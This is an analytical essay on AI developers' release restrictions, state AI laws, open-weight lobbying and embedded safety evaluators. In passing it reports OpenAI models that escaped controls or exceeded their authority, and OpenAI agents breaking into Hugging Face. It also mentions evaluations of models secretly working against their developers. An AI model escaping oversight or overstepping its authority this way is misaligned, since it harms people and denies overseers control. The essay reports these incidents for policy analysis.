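This makes it less likely that the companies invented their warnings for the public. Employees who thought the danger was a sales pitch would have little reason to argue about it among themselves or accuse their bosses of underestimating it. The sources were anonymous, though, and readers can't tell how representative they were. If the report was publicity, it was badly timed for Anthropic, which had recently sold shares to the public. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too*, the shares fell below their initial price for the first time that day, in premarket trading, though something else may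 have caused the fall.

The proposal to keep the best models internal deserves more suspicion than the employees' proposal to stop training, because it offers the companies commercial advantages that stopping would not. One version would let them sell products built on a powerful model, for business or scientific work, without giving outsiders the model's full abilities. Thompson had predicted in June that Anthropic would move in this direction and call it safety. A company with sole use of the best model could also use it to improve its own products and research. According to Business Today's summary of the report, researchers consider internal testing and use risky too.

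Anthropic's spokesperson agreed that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". The company said it had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to improve security. The delay presumably slowed its work, but better security also protects trade secrets. Outsiders don't know how long the delay lasted or what it cost. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

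The leaders' public proposals stopped short of what the most worried employees wanted. Two days earlier, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had called for "common limits" across the industry, with progress beyond them depending on how well laboratories understood their models. Freedom Bunker's sceptical *Anthropic, OpenAI Insiders Insist They’ve Built Something So Dangerous They Can’t Control* (2026) recalls that Dario Amodei wrote in September that companies must slow the pace of improvement, but that this did not mean halting training. A company loses less ground under a shared limit than by pausing alone, because its competitors have to slow down too.

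### A promise withdrawn

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets safety conditions for its own models, used to commit the company to pausing development if it lacked adequate safeguards. A new version took effect on 24 February 2026, and Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

There is a respectable safety argument for the change. If the most careful developer stops and the others don't, the public may face the same danger a few months later from a company that takes fewer precautions. The careful developer would also lose revenue and influence it might have used to reduce the danger. Anthropic's leaders seem to believe that their company is unusually careful, so they could have dropped the promise without caring any less about safety.

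But a company that is far ahead can easily pause without having promised to. The promise was most useful in a close race, when commercial pressure would be strongest, and Anthropic removed it for that case. The exception may also apply most of the time, given how quickly OpenAI released GPT-5.5 after Mythos.

Six weeks after dropping the promise, Anthropic withheld Mythos from the public. The two decisions are consistent if the company restrains itself only when it can bear the loss. In November, its spokesperson told Mills that it "may slow down or hold back even when it costs us". The word "may" leaves Anthropic with the choice that the old policy was supposed to remove.

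### Sorting the evidence

Either motive could explain most of these acts. The clearest exception is the 2016 email, which commercial self-interest explains poorly. OpenAI's own account in the GPT-4 report rules out safety as the sole motive. The training pauses suggest a safety motive and the withdrawn promise a commercial one, but the other motive could plausibly explain each.

| Act | Explanation from safety | Explanation from commerce | How well it separates the motives |
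|---|---|---|---|
| Sutskever's email, 2016 | Published research could help someone build unsafe AI | Weak, since OpenAI had no product and openness helped it recruit | Well, but only for one founder at one time |
| GPT-4's missing details, 2023 | Others might build such a model carelessly | Others might build a competing model | Well enough to exclude safety alone, but not to weigh the two |
| Meta opening some models and keeping Muse Wonder, 2026 | The strongest model could do most harm | The strongest model is worth most | Hardly at all |
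| Fable 5's limit on model building, June 2026 | It slows developers with poor safeguards | It slows all competitors at little cost | Slightly, towards commerce |
| OpenAI's pauses and the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra, 2026 | The models had escaped controls or exceeded their authority | Another incident could bring lawsuits, and the product was unreliable | Moderately, towards safety |
| Anthropic's delay to a training run, 2026 | Thieves might misuse a stolen model | Thieves might sell or copy it | Hardly at all without knowing the cost |
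| Anthropic's withdrawn promise to pause, February 2026 | Stopping alone could leave less careful firms in front | Stopping in a close race is expensive | Moderately, towards commerce |

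## Who gains from laws on model release

A firm can keep its own model weights private, but only a government can stop its competitors from publishing theirs. In 2023, Andrew Ng alleged that large closed firms were using fear to win laws that would do this. If he was right, the record should show that their lobbyists asked for duties that open developers can't meet, and that legislators passed a few of them. Legislators have written enough bills since then to check.

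### What SB 1047 required

California came closest to passing a law of the kind Ng feared. State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The final version, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered a model only if its training used more than 10²⁶ calculations and more than $100 million worth of computing. A company that fine-tuned such a model also counted as a developer if it used at least 3 × 10²⁵ calculations costing more than $10 million.

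The developer of a covered model had to protect it from theft, be able to shut it down, and publish a version of its safety plan. Before release, it had to assess whether the model could cause a "critical harm", such as mass deaths from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. It could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. From 2026 it also had to hire an outside auditor every year. If a violation did harm or put the public in imminent danger, the state could fine the developer up to 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, and up to 30% for a repeat. For a model trained with $400 million of computing, the maximum fines would be $40 million and $120 million.

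Some parts of the bill were fairly favorable to open weights. The duty to shut a model down applied only to copies that the developer controlled. The bill also didn't count harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably get elsewhere. This exclusion is a simple version of the marginal risk test.

But SB 1047 would also have required developers to take reasonable care over copies that other people had altered, including by removing the safeguards. A closed developer could have mostly met this requirement by not handing out copies. A developer that published weights would have had to argue that its model was acceptably safe even after a stranger retrained it, and no known safeguard reliably survives retraining. The bill might therefore have allowed a closed release of a sufficiently dangerous model but forbidden an open one.

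It would not have affected the open models of the time. Meta reported using about 3.8 × 10²⁵ calculations to train its largest Llama 3.1 model, well under the limit, and small developers were even further below it. Raising rivals' costs works best against rivals who can barely afford them, and a company that has just spent at least $100 million on one training run isn't in that position. If compliance had cost such a company $5 million, that would have added at most 5% to the cost of the run.

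### The firms that opposed it

OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed SB 1047. So did the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, the startup investor Y Combinator and many open-source developers. OpenAI argued that the federal government should regulate such risks, and that the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California. Anthropic asked for amendments, including fewer penalties before any harm occurred. After Wiener accepted some of the amendments, Dario Amodei wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though he wasn't certain.

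The Assembly passed the bill by 48 votes to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9, according to the encyclopedia article *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, objecting that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller specialised ones might be just as dangerous. The thresholds that limited the bill to those large models were also its best answer to the charge of regulatory capture.

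Meta's opposition to the bill is weak evidence against Ng's claim that large firms want regulation to hold back open competitors, because Meta published its models' weights and had the most to lose. OpenAI and Google's lobbying against the bill is stronger evidence. Both kept their best models closed, so they could have met the bill's requirements more easily than Meta, and the law could have held back their open competitors.

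Critics answer that large firms welcome rules they can easily meet and resist those that could hurt them. The record fits this fairly well. In May 2023 Sam Altman told a Senate hearing that he favoured an agency to license the most capable models. That November most of the large American developers signed an agreement to let governments test their models before release, though Platformer noted that it was non-binding. Fortune (2024) drew the same contrast in its account of SB 1047, in which OpenAI balked at turning promises the companies had already made into legal obligations.

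A company with good intentions could also prefer one national law to fifty state ones. The critics' answer also undercuts part of their original charge. A firm that fights every enforceable rule is avoiding regulation, not using it to keep out small competitors. That may be worse for the public, but it doesn't restrict open developers.

SB 1047 exempted small companies, but they still had their own reason to oppose it. If Meta had decided that publishing its next model was too legally risky, a startup using Llama would have lost its supplier, even though the startup itself would have paid nothing to comply with the bill.

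### How companies influence AI policy

For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues held 17 interviews with AI policy experts in January and February 2024, just before the fight over SB 1047. They spoke to congressional staff, academics and people at think tanks and advocacy groups, but to no one who then worked for a company developing general-purpose models. They defined capture as policy that results from industry influence and goes against the public interest. By that definition, neither a good law that Anthropic supports nor a bad law that no company wanted counts as capture.

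In 15 of the 17 interviews, experts said that companies influence policy by setting the agenda, steering officials towards some problems and away from others. Direct advocacy came up in 13 interviews, influence over academics in 10, control of the information officials receive in nine, and officials' deference to prestigious companies and influence over the media in seven each. The paper also cites a count of lobbyists working on AI in the United States, which rose by 120% between 2022 and 2023. Industry had hired 85% of them.

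Most of the experts feared that regulatory capture would produce weak rules or none, the opposite of what Ng and Yann LeCun had warned about. They cited companies' attempts to raise the computing threshold in the European Union's AI Act and to widen its exemption for open-source models. Lobbying can therefore produce exemptions for open models as well as restrictions on them. Most of the experts did not think American AI policy had been captured so far.

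These counts show how many experts mentioned a channel, not how well it works. Before asking which channels mattered, the interviewer showed each expert a table of possible ones, which may have prompted some answers. The sample was small, and the researchers found some of the experts through people they knew. Still, it is useful to know that the experts who worried a good deal about industry influence were mostly concerned about too little regulation.

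*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) takes the more traditional view that lawmakers who rush to protect the public may expose it to regulatory capture. It argues that AI is especially vulnerable because the technology changes quickly, a few companies hold most of the resources, and officials have to ask those same companies how it works. These are good reasons for governments to employ their own experts, but they don't show whether the companies will use their advantage to get strict rules or lenient ones.

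### Thresholds in the state laws

Newsom signed a milder California law, SB 53, in September 2025. That December, Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act after negotiating changes that brought it close to California's law. Illinois legislators also spared small developers in SB 315. Revenue thresholds spare them more directly than computing thresholds, which will cover more companies as training gets cheaper.

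| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (from January 2026) | RAISE Act (from January 2027) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Developers of models above 10²⁶ calculations and $100 million | Developers above 10²⁶ calculations with annual revenue over $500 million | Much the same as SB 53 |
| Ban on releasing a model | Yes, if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | No | No |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
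| Largest fine | 10% of training compute, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |

The two laws that passed mainly require large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents. Neither stops anyone from publishing model weights. A $1 million fine is 0.005% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion, so even breaking these laws would hardly hurt a large firm.

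When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it was probably asking for duties it already met, since it had published its own safety policy in 2023. But OpenAI, Google and Meta had similar policies by the time of the endorsement, and the law exempted the small companies that might have struggled to comply. It is hard to find a competitor whose costs the law raised much.

Firms have also funded both sides in elections. Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped fund Leading the Future, a political group that started in 2025 with more than $100 million and opposes many state AI laws. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports AI regulation. Closed developers wouldn't be funding opposing candidates if they all wanted the same protective rules.

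### OpenAI changes its position

OpenAI gave critics better evidence in March 2025, when it advised the White House on a national AI plan. It described DeepSeek as state-controlled and recommended that the United States and its closest allies ban Chinese models that created security risks or violated users' privacy. It also asked the federal government to relieve AI companies of state laws. Two months earlier, DeepSeek had published the weights of its R1 model, and it was selling access to R1 for far less than OpenAI charged for its own reasoning model.

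Security officials had real concerns about data going to China. But running published weights on an American server doesn't send data there, and a ban on such models would have removed a cheap competitor along with any remaining danger. This is the clearest recorded case of a closed developer asking the government for restrictions that could have applied to an open-weight rival.

The government didn't impose the ban. OpenAI published open weights that August, and a year later it signed a letter against restricting such models. On 9 September 2026, it called for mandatory national safety rules, as Reuters reported. A week later, Bolt (2026) argued in *Big AI’s Regulatory Push Has a Second Target* that the large firms' campaign for federal rules was also aimed at open-source AI. Whether national rules would hurt open developers depends on what the rules require of models.

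Suppose a law required every model above some level of ability to refuse 99% of dangerous requests, even after an attacker had spent $10,000 trying to change its behaviour. A closed developer could pass by not letting strangers fine-tune the model. A developer of open weights would almost certainly fail with current methods. Although the wording would be the same for both, the law would stop only the open developer. That might be the right result if the model could help someone start a pandemic, but it would also be worth a lot of money to the closed developer.

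### The letter of July 2026

Federal restrictions on open-weight models became a more serious prospect in July 2026. Moonshot had released Kimi K3, and the Trump administration was considering sanctions on Chinese laboratories it accused of distilling American models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). American legislators had also proposed a compulsory "kill switch" for AI models after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, according to CNA's *Nvidia, Microsoft and other tech giants back open-source AI models*. A kill switch cannot be made dependable in an open-weight model once thousands of people have copied the file.

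Startups objected first, in a letter the Little Tech Association sent to the administration on 22 July. *Cui Bono*, a commentary on the dispute, counts 179 startups represented in the letter. They warned that restricting access to foreign models could leave AI giants with a monopoly, according to The Indian Express' *Why Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta want the US to support open-weight AI*.

The better-known letter, organised by Nvidia, came two days later. *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't* (Constantin, 2026) reported 25 signatories at first, and there were more than 270 by 3 August. The text is in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The signatories accept that a developer loses control of published weights, but argue that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. They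 ask policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models that stifle competition or drive innovation overseas".

The signatories had much to gain. 吕 (2026), in *25家巨头高举开源大旗，OpenAI与Anthropic为何沉默？*, a Chinese business report, describes their interests. Nvidia sells chips to whoever runs the models and had announced a plan to spend $26 billion over five years on open-weight AI. Microsoft is a major shareholder in OpenAI, but it also rents out computers for running open models, so it earns money either way. Meta's free models make it harder for closed competitors to charge for theirs. The investment firms that signed own stakes in startups that can't afford to train a large model.

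The same article took OpenAI's absence as proof that the company was defending its commercial position. OpenAI signed within days, so either that conclusion was premature or signing required little commitment. The second explanation has some support. On 27 July Nvidia launched the Open Secure AI Alliance, whose members agreed to contribute tools for AI security. Shivam points out in *Open AI models gain industry support, but security commitments diverge* that neither OpenAI nor Google joined.

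By August the signatories included Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta, which are among the most valuable companies in the world. Most of the largest firms lobbied against restricting open weights. The firms with the most to gain from restrictions were those whose income depends on selling access to a closed model.

### What Anthropic asked for instead

Anthropic was the obvious company to suspect of self-interest, since it depended on a closed model and didn't sign. In his reply on 27 July, published by Anthropic, Amodei considered a ban on American businesses using Chinese open-weight models. He wrote that it would protect American AI companies from competition but wouldn't stop terrorists or criminals, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He is right about that, and it counts in his favour that he argued against a ban that would have steered paying customers towards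 Anthropic.

He asked for three other things, and *Cui Bono* notes that they match Anthropic's commercial position. Two of them were tighter control of advanced chips going to China and action against industrial-scale distillation, which would directly protect Anthropic's investment. The letter's signatories had also accepted that governments could act against unlawful copying, so the two sides disagreed less on distillation than the headlines suggested.

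The third was compulsory safety testing of every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, before release. Amodei would exempt less capable models, including those of startups and universities. He also rejected the letter's claim that broad access helps defenders, at least in biology, because an attacker might need days while a vaccine programme needs years. He wanted tests to determine whether open models were more dangerous, rather than have legislators decide in advance.

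The proposal would burden Anthropic and all but its smallest competitors. It leaves open the standard for passing, and depending on that standard, an even-handed test could become a ban on powerful open weights. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, has accused Amodei of wanting a "DMV for AI", after the American offices that issue driving licences. Fortune (2026) replied in August that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation. This dispute is about whether a licence should exist, but an open developer would want to know what the test requires.

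Some of the firms' lobbying has nothing to do with their competitors. In June 2026 Amodei, Altman and Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI asked Congress to require screening of purchases of synthetic biological materials that could be used in a weapon (Fortune, 2026). Such a law would cost the AI companies nothing, because the sellers of those materials would do the screening. But it would make dangerous answers from any model, open or closed, less useful, and so weaken one of the arguments for withholding weights. A firm interested only in keeping open competitors out would have no reason to ask for it.

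### Exemptions and disclosure

The White House moved toward what the letter's signatories wanted. An executive order of 2 June had led to a voluntary framework for checking advanced models for hacking risks. In early August, three people familiar with the framework told Dahlkamp and colleagues that it would focus on the top products of American developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic and would not apply to open-weight models. The government had not published the framework, so the claim rested on these anonymous sources.

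If they were right, developers of closed models would have to spend time on government reviews, while those who published their weights would not. This exemption is rather odd as a safety policy, because it covers the releases that nobody can undo. It makes more sense if open-weight models stay well behind the leading models.

Officials may have drafted the exemption before July, so its timing doesn't prove that the letter worked. If the closed firms wanted their competitors included, the exemption shows that they hadn't got their way.

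By November the administration was considering a gentler measure against Chinese models. Officials had discussed making American companies disclose on their websites that they used such models, according to a Reuters report carried by Hindustan Times. Airbnb, for example, uses Alibaba's Qwen for customer service, and Reuters had also found that an American government website was using one of Alibaba's models. Disclosure would cost a company very little directly, but some customers might object, and the report described the idea as a "name and shame" campaign. Sellers of American models, including Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic, would gain. It wasn't clear whether the plan had much support.

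On 2 December the Business Software Alliance, a trade group whose members include Microsoft, urged lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models. It argued that many industries benefit from these models, partly through lower costs (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*). Software companies buy a great deal of AI, so they also have a commercial interest in lower prices, though their customers may share it.

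### The rules in force

As of December 2026, no general American law or regulation in force forbids a developer to publish a model's weights. State laws require paperwork from the largest developers, and the federal reviews are voluntary. American officials have threatened Chinese developers with sanctions but have not restricted them. The harshest American measure of the year, the June directive on Fable 5, applied to a closed model. According to Ars Technica's *How Anthropic may have talked itself into an AI export ban* (2026), critics blamed Anthropic's own warnings for the directive. The Financial Times had counted five words about risk, regulation or restrictions in every thousand that Anthropic published that year, compared with 0.6 for OpenAI. If Anthropic issued those warnings to get its competitors regulated, the plan backfired badly.

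The European Union's AI Act goes further. Since August 2025 it has required developers of general-purpose models to document them, with lighter duties for open-source ones. The lighter duties don't apply to models that pose a "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers of those models must test them, reduce serious risks and report incidents, whether or not the weights are public. These duties could discourage developers from publishing very large models in Europe, since they can't easily fix problems in copies they no longer control. But the Act doesn't ban publication, and the French company Mistral published its trillion-parameter model in October.

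US restrictions on selling advanced chips to China probably limit the supply of open weights more than any other rules, though they don't mention release. Chinese companies have built many of the strongest open-weight models, and with more chips, Moonshot or DeepSeek could train and publish larger ones. The restrictions also cost Nvidia sales, which gives it another reason to dislike Anthropic's proposals. Amodei wants the chip rules tightened because he fears that an authoritarian government will use AI for military power and repression, and he says this fear applies whether or not the models are open. Tighter rules would still weaken Anthropic's competition.

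## Who gets access and who can check the reasons

American law mostly leaves release decisions to developers, so in April 2026 Anthropic decided who could use Claude Mythos Preview. It also supplied much of the evidence that the model was too dangerous for everyone else. People who accept that the danger was real can still object to Anthropic both choosing the users and supplying the evidence. A seller that picks its customers may favour some businesses over others, and outsiders have little reason to accept a restriction if they can't check the reasons for it.

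### How Anthropic chose its partners

Ten of the eleven launch partners were large companies. The Linux Foundation's *Introducing Project Glasswing* lists Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorgan Chase, Microsoft, Nvidia, Palo Alto Networks and the foundation itself.

On 2 June Anthropic announced that it was adding about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries, bringing the total to around 200. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the new organisations included providers of power, water, healthcare and communications, few of which had been in the first group. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access. Anthropic chose organisations whose software could cause a catastrophe if successfully attacked. For most of them, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

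This rule makes sense when places are scarce, because repairing one widely used program protects everybody who uses it. But it misses harm spread across many small programs. Suppose 2,000 hospitals each run their own records system, each covering 100,000 patients. Attacks on all of them would affect 200 million people, yet no single hospital would come close to qualifying. A model that lowers the cost of attacks also makes this kind of harm more likely, because small targets become worth attacking one at a time.

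The choice of partners is weak evidence of Anthropic's motives. Amazon and Google have invested in the company, but they also maintain software that billions of people depend on. Water companies don't obviously spend much on AI, so their inclusion counts slightly in Anthropic's favour. The announcement identifies the new members only by industry, so outsiders can't check how consistently Anthropic applied its rule.

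### Who was left out

Anthropic expects that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers will need the most advanced security tools. Even if the number is only 200,000, its partners in June amounted to one in a thousand of those who will need them.

ABI Research, a technology analysis firm, called the limited release practical because large suppliers can deal with the threats that would do the most damage. But it also thought the arrangement would strengthen the advantages those companies already had.

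ABI Research added that the programme largely excluded governments. Britain's AI Security Institute did test the model for danger, but such testing doesn't fix flaws in government software, such as a tax office's. Foreign organisations were in an even weaker position after the American government intervened in June, because it first restored access to Mythos 5 only for American organisations. A government's list of approved users can therefore be narrower than a company's.

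Volunteers who maintain open-source software may have needed paid help with repairs more than access to Mythos, since some were asking Anthropic to report flaws more slowly. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use of the model and donated $4 million. The Linux Foundation argues that Glasswing helps these maintainers, but it was a partner in the project, and $2.5 million of the donations went through it to two open-source security projects. The other $1.5 million went to the Apache Software Foundation.

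Anthropic offered some substitutes to those it excluded. It released Claude Security, a product that searches code with its publicly available models, and it offered the search tools it had built for partners to trusted security teams on request. These could work fairly well for finding flaws, which older models can often do, but less well for proving that an attacker could use one. They didn't help academics who wanted to test Anthropic's claims about Mythos itself. Anthropic said that when it expanded access later, it would give priority to safety testers, infrastructure providers and maintainers of critical open-source software.

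OpenAI has also given some users more access than others. It began releasing GPT-6 Astra to selected customers in September, and by December anyone could pay to use GPT-6.2 Astra. Ordinary customers can't turn off the safeguards, but the AI Security Institute measured both models' hacking ability without them. Anthropic has done much the same since June, when it began selling Fable with hacking help blocked.

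Setting access separately for each of a model's abilities is fairer than choosing a list of partners, because a small firm that doesn't qualify for help with hacking can still use the rest of the model. But the developer still writes the criteria and judges the applications, and a firm it turns down has no public body to appeal to.

### Evidence that would support a restriction

Bruce Schneier complained on Schneier on Security in June that Anthropic "just says 'trust us'". Four kinds of evidence would reduce the need for trust, and some of each kind existed for Mythos.

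| What an outsider would want | What people could see by June 2026 | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| How often the model is wrong | About 9% of 1,752 checked reports were false alarms | The rate in the partners' own searches, and how many flaws the model missed |
| A comparison with models anyone can use | Outside companies had tried cheaper or older models on a few of the same flaws | A full search of the same software by an older model on the same budget |
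| Tests by someone the developer doesn't control | The AI Security Institute had run the model on practice networks | Tests against a network with active defenders |
| A condition for ending the restriction | Anthropic said it needed strong safeguards | A standard that outsiders could compare with test results |

An invented example shows why the comparison matters. Suppose a restricted model and a freely available one search the same programs on the same budget. The restricted model reports 100 flaws, of which 90 are real. The free model reports 200, of which 80 are real, and 70 of those are among the restricted model's 90. The developer could truthfully announce 90 real flaws, but an attacker would need the restricted model to find only 20 of them. An attacker using the free model would also have to sort through 120 false alarms. At 15 minutes each, that would take 30 hours of skilled work,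 which would deter an amateur more than a government.

How a developer chooses its sample also matters. In its May update, Anthropic used the checked reports to estimate that Mythos was on track to have found nearly 3,900 high- or critical-severity flaws in open-source software. This estimate, like the false-alarm rate, is fair only if the unchecked reports resemble the checked ones.

Anthropic's condition for ending the restriction was particularly hard to apply because it wasn't tied to a published standard. On 2 June, a week before Fable went on sale, Anthropic wrote that it still had not developed the safeguards needed for a general release.

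A developer could instead announce in advance that a restriction will end after six months, or sooner if outside testers spend 1,000 hours on the safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak. If the model still looked too dangerous after six months, the developer could extend the restriction and publish its reasons. This would make it harder for the developer to keep a restriction just because it was profitable, or to drop one just because a competitor had launched something.

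Even good evidence would leave some doubt. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how people might lose control of AI, says that test results often reveal little about other settings. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluations at Stanford, sums up the situation as "a mess" and adds that results vary more as testers move from one model to a system of several agents.

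### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei pledged to place outside evaluators inside Anthropic. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, with "employee-like access". Later that month, both companies agreed to work with outside auditors or evaluators under the voluntary White House accord.

Anthropic carried out more of its pledge. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported on 15 October that Anthropic had given company computers and office space to six staff of METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced models. These staff could see roughly what the company's own risk assessors see, except for customer data, legally privileged information and the models' architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about risks, but it can require narrow redactions. METR can publicly dispute a redaction without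 revealing what it covers.

Other evaluators at Anthropic have weaker rights. SecureBio, which is reviewing the company's account of chemical and biological risks, is on the lowest of three levels and needs approval to publish.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious people and some is commercially sensitive. Independent evaluators can instead read the private material and tell the public what they conclude. Anthropic also says evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate.

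METR's work on another question shows how much the public still has to take on trust. In a project that began before the September pledge, METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports the main finding, that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR could freely state its broad conclusions about risk, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

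Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He said the details were commercially sensitive and might also help other developers go faster, which would increase the danger. Outsiders can't separate the commercial reason from the safety one, as with the details OpenAI left out of its GPT-4 report.

The access was still useful, because METR reached its own conclusions. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that Anthropic's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. An earlier review had weaker terms. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose that Anthropic could have vetoed publication,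 though it made no redactions. The possibility of a veto can still make reviewers more careful about what they write.

### OpenAI's narrower version

OpenAI began by setting out seven principles for how it wanted assessors to work. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that these included time for the company to fix problems before publication. A delay makes sense for a software flaw that criminals could use, but less sense for a finding that managers had ignored a warning.

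In October OpenAI fired three employees who had worked on safety. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them believed they were fired over how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI said the three had broken its rules on handling sensitive information. Either way, other employees may now hesitate to talk to outside evaluators.

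On 16 November the company announced its first four assessors in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*:

- Apollo Research, with six people for four months, is examining whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice.
- METR is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and plans a separate test of the company's monitoring.
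- Transluce has six weeks to study how well OpenAI's own tests catch behaviour such as deception, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
- Goodfire is analysing models during training. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* notes that its work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will also publish findings.

These assessors can see valuable material, including source code and unreleased models. But Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. In the same article, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to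 speak to staff it hasn't approved in advance.

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI can often also approve the members of the assessors' teams. It cites a footnote in which OpenAI admitted that METR's assessment would be narrower than METR had proposed. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but OpenAI wrote the footnote itself.

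Apollo's terms show how much such limits can matter. If an engineer told Apollo that someone had skipped a test, Apollo could publish this only if OpenAI formally confirmed it or Apollo established it another way. If OpenAI refused to confirm it, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how that limited its conclusions. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but concludes that the programme doesn't meet Altman's promise. That seems right, since the assessors need approval to talk to staff and few employees do.

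Outside review teams may also be too small. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," the security specialist Jacob Krell said of METR's team at Anthropic, in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He contrasted the team with the much larger teams of examiners who work inside big banks. After the Hugging Face attack, outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI. They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered significantly worse than a person's.

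Companies also choose their own evaluators, and it isn't settled who should pay them. Goodfire may have unusually close commercial ties to OpenAI, which reportedly considered buying it for more than $5 billion.

Most of the evaluators are studying how models behave inside the company or how fast AI is speeding up research. For disputes about release, the biggest gap is that neither kind of study establishes how much danger a public release would add to what people can already do, or whether the company is right to refuse a particular customer access. SecureBio's review comes closest, but it covers only chemical and biological weapons.

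### A board to choose the early users

In *The Time Is Now to Develop Community Norms for the Release of Foundation Models* (2022), Percy Liang, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues proposed that a review board decide who gets early access to a model. If Anthropic had used an independent board of this kind for Mythos, a university or a small security firm could have explained how it would use the model and protect its account. The board could have reserved places for applicants with no commercial value to Anthropic and published its reasons for each choice.

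A board could be slow. If an equivalent open-weight model will appear in five months, a board that takes two months to choose the users uses up 40% of the time defenders have to prepare. It could save time by approving categories of applicants in advance, such as hospitals that meet a security standard. The developer would still have to supply the chips, and the parties would need to agree on who is responsible if an approved user causes harm.

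Choosing users fairly doesn't show that the restriction is necessary. The board would also have to examine the claim that the model is dangerous, or leave that to separate evaluators.

### An exemption in return for open weights

The Manhattan Institute's proposal would give large developers the antitrust exemption they want for cooperating on security. In return, they would release open-weight models on a schedule, after the models had passed an independent risk evaluation.

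A release schedule would help startups, because American open-weight releases have been irregular and a company can't plan a product around a model that might never get a successor. It would also give developers a regular occasion to publish something instead of keeping things secret by default.

But the models must be strong enough to compete with Chinese ones, safe enough to publish and not so good that they threaten the developers' main business. The institute acknowledges that few models may meet all three conditions. If the best open-weight models are only about four months behind in general ability, an American developer would probably have to publish a model close to what it was still selling.

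The trade is also voluntary, so a developer that values secrecy more than the antitrust protection could decline it. A developer that accepted could offer its least useful qualifying model. Regulators would have to make sure that firms allowed to cooperate on security didn't also agree on prices. The proposal wouldn't help an excluded defender who needs the most powerful model immediately.

### Public bodies that set access levels

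Toh and Jain would have national AI safety institutes or a standards body decide how widely each model may spread. Their scheme has three tiers:

1. Models for learning would have limited abilities and could have open weights. People could use them anonymously.
2. Models for exploration would serve researchers and businesses. Users of the more capable ones might have to register, prove their identity and accept monitoring.
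3. Frontier models would be available only to vetted organisations for approved purposes, and nobody could download the weights.

The public body would rate a model on its capability, its autonomy, the consequences of failure in the field where people use it, and its declared purpose and safety record. The highest rating would decide the tier, so a developer couldn't get a powerful model into the first tier by calling it educational. The autonomy scale runs from zero, for a system that only answers prompts, to four, for one that can acquire resources or change how it is deployed.

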